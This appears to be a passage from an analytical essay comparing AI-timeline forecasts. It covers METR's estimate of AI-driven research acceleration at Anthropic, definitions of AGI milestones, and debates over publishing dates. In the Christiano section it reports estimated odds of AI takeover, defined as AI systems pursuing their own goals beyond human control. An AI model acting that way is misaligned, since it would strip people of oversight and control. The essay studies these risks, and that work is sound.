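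That row also assumes that nothing else holds research back. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, and AI can shorten only the other half. If AI makes that other half *k* times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/*k*) times as fast. This is 1.3 when *k* is 2, 1.8 when *k* is 10, and always less than 2. Six years' worth of progress would then take at least three years, however good the AI was. More chips would raise the limit, as would AI that chose experiments well enough to need fewer of them.

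Bottlenecks also make it hard to interpret figures about code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagreed. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that if researchers used to spend half their time on other strictly necessary work, and they waste no code, their code output can't more than double. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the extra code adds little. Another reader suspected that much of the code adds little, because teams can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

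### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's main estimate depends less on such arguments, because it is based on how quickly the models improved, which already reflects any bottleneck that has slowed the work. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited the researchers in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

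According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks (including scores for unreleased models), training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

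In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and the way the questions were framed.

By November 2026, METR had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

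METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over a baseline of 1, so AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their November update.

The estimate depends a good deal on METR's analysis choices, and other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading. At 1.4, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at about 1.3, which shortens a six-year wait in the table above by less than a year and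 a half.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos and no other change in pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Outsiders can't check most of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The most serious loss for forecasters is the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz summarises METR as having seen no bottleneck that would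 stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the reasoning, which readers would need to tell whether the speed-up is steady or compounding.

The redactions are harder to accept because Anthropic's public and private statements had differed before. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea of what Anthropic knew. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"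 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed their early warning threshold.

### Google's steady pace and the case for a one-time jump

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

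A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November. He may have been describing newer models than the October report did. Both statements could also be true of the same models, because if progress gets harder each year, a company could need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weak evidence of an acceleration because it isn't backed by a measurement that could be compared with the October index.

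The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers the most specific alternative explanation of METR's result in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. The best scores on the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Scores for Anthropic's models didn't speed up similarly until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because the agents weren't good enough yet. So perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

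If this is right, forecasters who extrapolated the faster trend since 2024 had already counted the speed-up and shouldn't move their dates for it again. The explanation fits Google's steady pace and METR's lower figure for all developers. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But it had interviews and internal data that nostalgebraist didn't, and it still judged AI to be the main cause. More data should help separate the explanations. Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate if the gain was one-time, whereas a self-reinforcing speed-up should make the line steeper during 2027.

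Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. METR's figure depends partly on unreleased models, which customers can't pay for, so slower revenue growth doesn't refute it. The slower growth does suggest that faster progress inside a company may take a while to reach the wider economy. Tadepalli pointed out that METR's finding covers only AI research.

### Christiano and Clark

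In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that would collect most of a star's energy. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* called these "relatively modest timelines". In a new interview published on 16 November 2026, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers didn't slow down. Patel describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

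Spread evenly, Christiano's earlier 15% gives a 2% to 3% chance a year, and moving from that to one third multiplies the odds by about twenty. That probably overstates the revision, because he may always have expected the yearly chance to rise. But even if he had put all 15% in the twelve months after November 2026, his odds would have nearly tripled. Some of the change could come from the different milestones, since AI might be able to overthrow a government well before it could build a Dyson sphere. The new figure is also conditional on there being no slowdown, and the old one may not have been.

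Christiano said his main worry for the very short term was that AI development is increasingly automated, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of labour going into it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz presents the new predictions as a reaction to METR's report. Christiano said only that the danger had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks", so it is unclear how much of the revision was due to the report.

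Most headlines instead quoted Christiano's estimates of the chance that AI systems take control from people, including *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026). The three-year figure applies only if AI companies take no proactive steps. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people who want to stop them can't. This requires AI to become powerful enough and people to lose control of it, so a takeover should be less likely than superintelligence. Dividing the 10% by his one-third estimate for superintelligence doesn't give the chance that superintelligence would take over, because only the 10% accounts for a possible slowdown.

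Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. This single estimate doesn't show whether he revised his view, but it is more than twice the 26% Greenblatt gave in April 2026 for much the same milestone. Clark can see evidence that METR had to leave out, but he also has a stake in a company whose value depends on how capable people expect its models to become. Anthropic's official position is more cautious. In *When AI builds itself*, the company describes a trend that could lead to AI designing its own successor, but adds that this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable.

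Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate is well above that, so the November evidence gave Greenblatt a reason to revise that some others didn't have. Mowshowitz changed his own view little. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

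### Erdil, Kokotajlo and a fixed supply of chips

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, was one of the best-known defenders of long AGI timelines. On Patel's podcast in April 2025, he said he expected AI that could replace a remote worker around 2045. He argued that AI still lacked several important abilities, and that earlier breakthroughs had come with enormous growth in computing power, which companies could sustain for only a few more years. In a conversation that Epoch AI published, he agreed that his timelines were about three times as long as his colleague Matthew Barnett's.

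In November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. If he means roughly what he meant by replacing a remote worker, his median moved five years earlier in a year and a half, and the expected wait fell from about 20 years to about 13. If full automation is the harder milestone, he has revised his estimate by more than that. He still expects far slower change than Kokotajlo, who told Patel that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

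In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion over the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil traced the disagreement to one premise, the "software-only singularity". Under this premise, AI researchers could keep making AI more efficient with a fixed supply of chips and, apart from what AI generates, a roughly fixed supply of data. Each gain would speed up the next through many orders of magnitude, so ten years of progress might take six months.

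Whether the loop keeps going depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI has taken over research at a company that gets no more chips, and its first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. If together they do research twice as fast, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second doubling takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, progress slows down despite the growing workforce. The fixed supply of chips can also slow progress, because twice as many researchers have to share it for their experiments.

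| Doubling the AI workforce makes research | Each doubling of efficiency takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.5 times as much research as the last | 3.8 years |
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 times as much research as the last | 21 years |
| Twice as fast | 3 times as much research as the last | 113 years |

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on something like the top row, probably with a much faster first doubling. He also expects current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn from, to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates. Erdil thinks the evidence so far is insufficient to give an explosion a high probability, though he doesn't claim to know that the loop would fizzle out. He can therefore put the chance of an explosion within three years as high as 20% and still have a median of 2040.

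Forecasters can't tell from METR's finding which row is right. Anthropic's supply of chips wasn't fixed during the period METR studied, and human researchers were still directing the work. Kokotajlo would expect a single doubling in the pace of progress at the start of an explosion, but a doubling is also compatible with Erdil's view that AI can make research considerably faster before chips and harder problems slow it down again.

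## Changes of definition that look like changes of date

It is hard to tell how much Erdil's view changed when his estimate moved from 2045 to 2040, because replacing a remote worker and full automation may not be the same milestone. Many other reported revisions have the same problem, because people use "AGI" for milestones that they themselves expect years apart.

### The definitions side by side

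The table below ranks eight milestones that people have called AGI or used in its place. Three come from surveys. AI academics estimated in a 2023 survey when unaided machines would outperform people at every task and when all human occupations would be fully automatable. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts and successful forecasters about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

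| Milestone | What the AI must do | Date given for it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks that most people can typically do | Legg, November 2026: 65% before 2028 |
| Automated Coder | Be worth more to the leading AI company, for coding, than all its human software engineers | August 2026 medians: Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 |
| 2026 panel's milestone | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median expert: 2050 |
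| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | April 2026 medians: Kokotajlo mid-2029, Lifland mid-2033 |
| Full AGI | Everything human minds can do, including new scientific theories and symphonies | Legg, December 2025: three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Hassabis's AGI | The full cognitive range of the human brain | Hassabis, October 2026: within two to three years |
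| 2023 survey, tasks | Every task, physical ones included, better and more cheaply than people | Median: 2047 |
| 2023 survey, occupations | Make every human occupation fully automatable | Median: 2116 |

The ranking is rough. A minimal AGI wouldn't need to write software, since most people can't, and an Automated Coder might be very bad at ordinary office work. The panel's milestone requires less skill than TED-AI but covers every occupation without exception.

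The dates don't follow the ranking. The panel's milestone leaves out physical work, yet its date is later than the one for "every task" in the 2023 survey. The 69-year gap between the survey's own two medians, which the AI Futures Project cites, is even odder. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to fill every occupation soon afterwards. The survey also got very different answers depending on whether it asked for the chance of arrival by a given year or for the year that matched a given chance. A question's wording can move the date by decades when most respondents haven't thought much about it.

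Forecasters can also define the same term differently. In its model, the AI Futures Project counts TED-AI as reached when an AI with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Greenblatt uses the same term in his post for Redwood Research, but he worries that this test is weaker than the group intended. He adds that the AI must also beat the top human experts in any reasonably important field of research that people can do remotely.

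### What a change of label is worth

Several forecasters have dated more than one milestone at the same time, which shows how far a date can move when only the definition changes. All the medians below are from spring 2026. An area reaches "parity" when people would rather dismiss every human working in it than go back to the AI of 2020.

| Forecaster | Easier milestone | Harder milestone | Gap |
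|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, mid-2028 | TED-AI, mid-2029 | 1 year |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research, early 2030 | Parity in AI production, mid-2032 | Over 2 years |
| Lifland | Automated Coder, mid-2030 | TED-AI, mid-2033 | 3 years |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research, early 2031 | Parity in the AI industry's whole supply chain and in war, late 2034 | Over 3.5 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had each just moved their AGI medians by about a year and a half, one of their larger revisions. For everyone in the table except Kokotajlo, quoting the wrong milestone would have shifted the date by more than that.

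The gap between a forecaster's medians for two events is also not the same as the time the forecaster expects between them. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity arrives before 2035, he expects TED-AI to take only about 1.75 years more. Suppose, for example, that a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years. Of the nine equally likely combinations, four take four years or less and five take seven or more, so the median for the whole project is seven years. That is five years more than the median for the first stage, although the second stage has a median of only two. Adding 1.75 years to Greenblatt's median date for parity gives late 2032, well before his median for TED-AI.

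The definition of a milestone can also change while the date barely changes. Lifland's median for automated coding was 2030 in April 2025 and mid-2030 in April 2026, but the first date was for the superhuman coder and the second was for the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project had adopted as its main coding milestone in between. A superhuman coder has to be very fast, and a company has to be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The Automated Coder only has to match what the human coders could produce without AI. In the forecast published with AI 2027, Lifland estimated that going from human speed and cost to the superhuman coder's would take about seven months at 2024's pace, with an 80% range of one month to four years. His date for the original milestone had therefore probably moved later by several months.

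Even careful forecasters mistake a change of definition for a change of date. The AI Futures Project wrote that Moravec predicted AGI for 2010 and later revised the date to 2040, but his 2010 date was only for hardware.

### Hassabis's two to three years

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and now runs Google DeepMind, estimated in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) reports that earlier that year his estimate was three to five years.

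Some of that cut comes only from the passage of time, and the near end of Hassabis's range may hardly have moved. If he gave the earlier range in January, it ran from January 2029 to January 2031. His new range runs from October 2028 to October 2029, so the near end is only three months earlier and the far end fifteen months earlier. If he gave the earlier range in July, the differences are nine and twenty-one months. Hinton, by contrast, kept saying roughly 5 to 20 years, so the calendar dates moved later.

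Hunt gives Hassabis's definition only for the new estimate, so he may have used a different one before. But an easier definition probably doesn't explain the shorter wait, because the October definition is one of the most demanding in use. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that he has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Someone would have to train a model specially for this test, because the training data of ordinary commercial models includes the answer. An AI that meets Hassabis's definition could therefore exist for some time before anyone confirmed it this way.

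Hassabis's definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, which he expects by October 2029. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, and Legg's December 2025 estimate that full AGI will follow three to six years later still holds, full AGI will arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Headlines that give Legg's date as 2028 and Hassabis's as two to three years away make the two founders seem to agree, but their dates for full AGI are probably at least a year apart.

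Hassabis also didn't say how likely AGI is to arrive within his range. If he meant 50%, his median is late 2029 or earlier, but if he meant 90%, it is earlier still.

### The "three-year delay" of January 2026

The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* was one of the articles that compared mismatched figures from AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's next model. It reported that AI would be able to code autonomously in the 2030s "rather than 2027", and that superintelligence was now due in 2034. It called this "about a three-year delay". It also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which should have shown that 2027 was the wrong starting point.

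The change in the coding date can be reconstructed step by step.

| Figure | Date | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's most likely year for a superhuman coder | 2027 | |
| Kokotajlo's median for it, April 2025 | 2028 | The statistic |
| Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, January 2026 | Late 2029 | His view, and an easier milestone |
| New model's median for the Automated Coder, using Lifland's inputs | Late 2030 | The forecaster |
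| New model's date for a superhuman coder, with each of Lifland's inputs at its median | December 2031 | The milestone and the statistic |

The date moves by almost five years from the first row to the last, but Kokotajlo changed his mind only between the second row and the third, a difference of about a year and a half. Adding seven months to account for the easier milestone makes it about two years, which is broadly consistent with the two-and-a-half-year shift in his AGI median.

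Lifland's AGI median moved later by about three and a half years over the same period, so The Independent's figure was fairly close to his revision, but only by coincidence. The AI Futures Project says the Washington Post made a further mistake by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians Kokotajlo had posted on social media.

The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year, though the information was available. Astral Codex Ten had announced the scenario in April 2025 under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and advised readers to treat it as faster than about 80% of possibilities. After the articles came out, the group wrote to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong, according to a comment under the AI Futures Project's clarification.

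### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made all its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as technically feasible. A forecaster who stops allowing for a slowdown will name an earlier date even without learning anything new about AI.

The effect on Kokotajlo's date can be estimated from his August forecast. He gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030, figures that a log-normal curve fits almost exactly. Let *q* be the chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent the milestone throughout this period. With that possibility included, his median is the date when the conditional forecast reaches

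0.5 / (1 − *q*)

| Chance of a long slowdown | Date the conditional forecast must reach | Kokotajlo's median moves later by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 2 months |
| 20% | 62.5% | 5 months |
| 30% | 71% | 9 months |

Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 in April and seven or eight months earlier in August. If his April forecast included a 27% chance of a long slowdown, removing that chance would explain the whole revision. Lifland's date moved by about half a year, which a chance of less than 10% would explain. His forecast doesn't reach 90% until 2070, so even a small reduction in the probabilities pushes his median much later.

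These are upper limits. Some of the forecasters had been ignoring slowdowns all along, so the new condition changed nothing for them. Lifland explained in December 2025 that his coding date was later than the model's mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data, not government action. A short slowdown would also only delay the milestone, which has a smaller effect than the table shows.

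The confusion began with the original forecast. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published a chart of superhuman coder dates for AI 2027 that assumed no catastrophe, no major supply disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves. On the same page, they said their all-things-considered forecast took geopolitics and the economy into account. A reader comparing the April 2025 and August 2026 forecasts could therefore find that the conditions matched or that they had changed, depending on which figure they used.

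### The panel that said 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) covers a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May. Respondents estimated when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it does so this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate prediction. Greenblatt's median for TED-AI that spring was about mid-2034 and Kokotajlo's was mid-2029, so the experts' median was roughly 16 to 21 years later than theirs.

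It's unclear whether the panel's milestone was harder. Beating nine professionals in ten is easier than matching the best experts. But "every occupation" means that a single profession where AI falls short can delay the date, while the AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI lets AI fail at 5% of remote jobs.

The panel's condition makes the gap look smaller than it is. The question assumes arrival this century, so it leaves out the possibility that AI reaches the milestone after 2100 or never. If a panellist gave that possibility a 20% chance, their overall median would be the year when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which is later than the year they reported.

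Four forecasters dated several milestones that spring, and they put each harder milestone one to four years later. If the panel's milestone is one such step beyond TED-AI, the difference in definition explains at most about a quarter of the panel's 16-year gap with Greenblatt. The rest would be disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

But that comparison takes the step from people who expect AI to speed up its own development. If that happens, AI may master the last few occupations within a couple of years of the first ones. Someone who expects steadier progress could think AI will write nearly all software in 2032 but not outdo good psychotherapists and trial lawyers until 2050. For that person, the word "every" might account for most of the gap. How much a definition matters therefore depends on how fast the forecaster expects progress to be, and the panel's single date isn't enough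 to fully separate the two explanations.

Erdil has thought about these questions as much as Kokotajlo has but expects much slower change, which suggests that pace matters a great deal. It would be a better test to ask the panel when it expects the Automated Coder and TED-AI as well. If its experts also put those in the 2040s, differences in definition would explain little of their disagreement with Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

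### Recognising a real revision

A change of date shows a change of mind only if both dates are for the same milestone, use the same statistic and rest on the same conditions. In 2020 Lifland gave a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, and in 2021 his median for transformative AI was 2060. These are different milestones, so the 19-year gap doesn't show how far his view moved. He told the AI Futures Project's readers that he can't remember his AGI date in 2020 but that it was probably later than 2041.

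A forecaster can keep the same definition but change their mind about what an AI would need to be able to do to meet it. This is a real revision, because the predicted event hasn't changed. Cotra made one in 2022, when she decided that a less capable AI could have a transformative effect. Kokotajlo made one in April 2026, when he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle.

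Kokotajlo's forecasts before and after his move from late 2029 to mid-2028 that April are fairly comparable. Both dates in the AI Futures Project's update are medians for the Automated Coder, and the conditions were equally vague each time. The conditions did not match when he moved to November 2027 in August. Even when two forecasts don't match, the size of the change helps show whether the mismatch could explain it. A mismatch that shifts the date by one to four years could easily account for Kokotajlo's August move of seven or eight months, but not for Lifland's move from 2060 to the early 2030s.

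The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem by asking the same question twice. In summer 2025 it asked its panel how likely AI was to reach various levels of impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. It asked again nine months later, and *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the experts and superforecasters now expected a larger impact. The year and the scale were the same both times, so a change of definition can't explain the difference.

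## Declining to name a date and publishing probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute could tell that its panellists had changed their minds because they gave numbers both times. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than twenty years, declines to give a date. He has explained why in a 2017 essay, a 2021 dialogue and a 2025 book with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

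He used to predict specific years. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself into superintelligence was 2020, and he once spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. In the 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he said that the correct answer at the time was "I don't know", but that his mistake didn't prove nobody else could do better.

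### Predicting AGI without predicting when

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think it is easy to predict that dangerous AI is coming but hard to predict when. They compare this to 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government about atomic weapons but couldn't have told it that the first would be ready to test in six years.

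Yudkowsky argued this more fully in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then helped build a working aeroplane within two years. The 2025 supplement gives Wright's figure as a thousand years. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first such reaction.

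Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. His point was that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same fifty years before a breakthrough as two years before it, so a date based on that feeling carries little information. He wasn't claiming that experts always predict breakthroughs too late, since other people had said flight was decades away when it really was. His argument is a good objection to Karpathy's "it just feels like a decade to me", but a weaker one to forecasts based on measured trends.

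A reader of the essay compared the problem to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Each roll has a 5% chance of success, so the expected wait never gets shorter, though you can still state the odds. The same would be true of a constant 5% chance of AGI each year, but nobody knows the actual probability.

Measured trends don't fully solve the problem of naming a date. Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if that were true, nobody could calculate when the world would end without knowing today's minimum. Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons have the same problem, because they don't know what horizon an Automated Coder needs.

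As with Cotra's model, an error in the estimated requirement changes the predicted date less when the trend is faster. An error of ten IQ points moves Yudkowsky's doomsday by fifteen years, but at the recent growth rate of effective compute, a thousandfold error about what AGI needs moves its date by only about three years. This assumes that more effective compute eventually produces AGI, which Yudkowsky doubted in 2021.

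Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Metaculus, where the community's date for "truly general AI" moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. These revisions are good evidence that the 2021 date was poor, but weaker evidence that the arrival date is unknowable, because both moved the date earlier. Forecasters can learn to correct a consistent bias, and they could see this one only because Metaculus had published its dates.

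### What a number does to the people who hear it

In 2021 Yudkowsky called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that if he turned his intuitions into probabilities and relied on those probabilities, they would be worse than the intuitions. He also thought that a long, careful report like Cotra's gave its numbers more authority than they deserved, despite its caveats. He added that thinking about timelines was bad for people's mental health.

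Forecasters influence each other. In mid-2024, Lifland moved his median AGI date three years earlier, partly because he had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. But writing down a forecast can also reveal bad intuitions. If Lifland hadn't recorded one for the MATH benchmark, he might not have noticed how unreliable his doubts about language models were.

Declining to give a number doesn't stop a researcher from influencing readers either. In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky said that his own behaviour seemed to imply a median "well before 2050". Readers who trust him will move their own estimates earlier but have to guess by how much.

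A researcher might also decline to name a date because an early one could encourage AI companies to race. Yudkowsky expressed a similar concern about research methods, writing that if he had thought a technique called mixture of experts was promising, he wouldn't have called attention to it, because "I don't want to make timelines shorter". He doesn't give the risk of a race as his reason for withholding a year.

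Withholding information makes more sense for methods than for dates. A useful method directly helps whoever adopts it, whereas a date can at most persuade companies to hurry, and their own chief executives already predict AGI within a few years. Any warning that AGI may be near could also encourage a race, even if it names no year. Yudkowsky and Soares give such a warning when they say humanity should react soon.

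### The bet with Bryan Caplan

Yudkowsky has come closest to naming a date in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist has to pay first because the pessimist can't collect after the world ends.

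Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors*, described this as 50-50 odds on 2030, though "not totally seriously". The odds are even only if Yudkowsky can't earn interest on the $100. If he can invest it for thirteen years at a real return of *r* a year, he breaks even when the chance of the world ending is

1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2

The figure is 50% at zero interest, 35% at 2%, 17% at 4% and about zero at 5.5%. Caplan (2017) therefore saw the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from the publicity, the bet was just a loan.

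The bet is also about human survival rather than AGI. Yudkowsky loses if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AGI arrived years earlier. He added that his offer didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets in 2016, including one against the Go program AlphaGo, while Caplan had won all of his, and Yudkowsky joked that he was using Caplan's luck to save the world. But he admitted that people might draw conclusions from his feeling that survival until 2030 "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask".

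### Ord's case for broad timelines

People who publish probabilities usually agree with Yudkowsky that nobody knows the date, but they think this is a reason to state how uncertain they are. Because their forecasts are written down rather than left as unstated intuitions, others can find and correct mistakes in them, as a reader did in Cotra's 2022 forecast and titotal did in the models behind AI 2027.

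Toby Ord argues in a piece published by Forethought that planning requires a whole probability distribution. He thinks it should be broad, because well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must assume most of the others are wrong. Many of those people are also very uncertain. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide. Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

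Planners need to know how likely transformative AI is to arrive at different times, which a single date doesn't show. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore the other 65% of the probability.

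Ord thinks ministers may respond to uncertainty by choosing whichever plausible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. Waiting until the date is less uncertain is no better, because by then there may only be time for crude responses.

He wants governments to do much more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may neglect later dates. If it arrives in 2035, different companies may be in the lead, and China may make far better chips. Work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, could matter a great deal.

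Ord once thought AGI was too close for him to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive by then. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. His median is 2038, so a twelve-year project would still keep about half its expected value.

Early work has an advantage that this calculation leaves out, since fewer people work on AI risk now than probably will later. Even so, Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should choose it about half the time.

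Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue includes an objection to treating a broad distribution as the modest choice. A distribution with a median 50,000 years away is extremely wide, but it also implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Ord's distribution likewise gives an 80% chance that transformative AI won't arrive within five years, which is a substantial claim. He can defend it by citing the range of expert opinion, but not just by saying he is uncertain.

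Whether a planner needs such numbers depends on the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act now, and the possibility that dangerous AI will arrive soon may be reason enough. Someone choosing between a one-year project and a ten-year one needs at least a rough idea of the odds.

Publishing a forecast can backfire, as it did for AI 2027 in the headlines of January 2026. Ord says most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expects the complaints to come in 2027, and worries that people will then dismiss other warnings about AI too.

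Forecasters who publish probabilities may also be offered bets on them. After someone on Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, another reader offered a bet in which the forecaster would either win $3,000 or lose $1,000. At 25%, the forecaster's expected profit was zero. The reader also proposed settling the bet by whether knowledge-work employment was collapsing, which might not happen for years after AGI arrives.

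### Making Anthropic's "early 2027" testable

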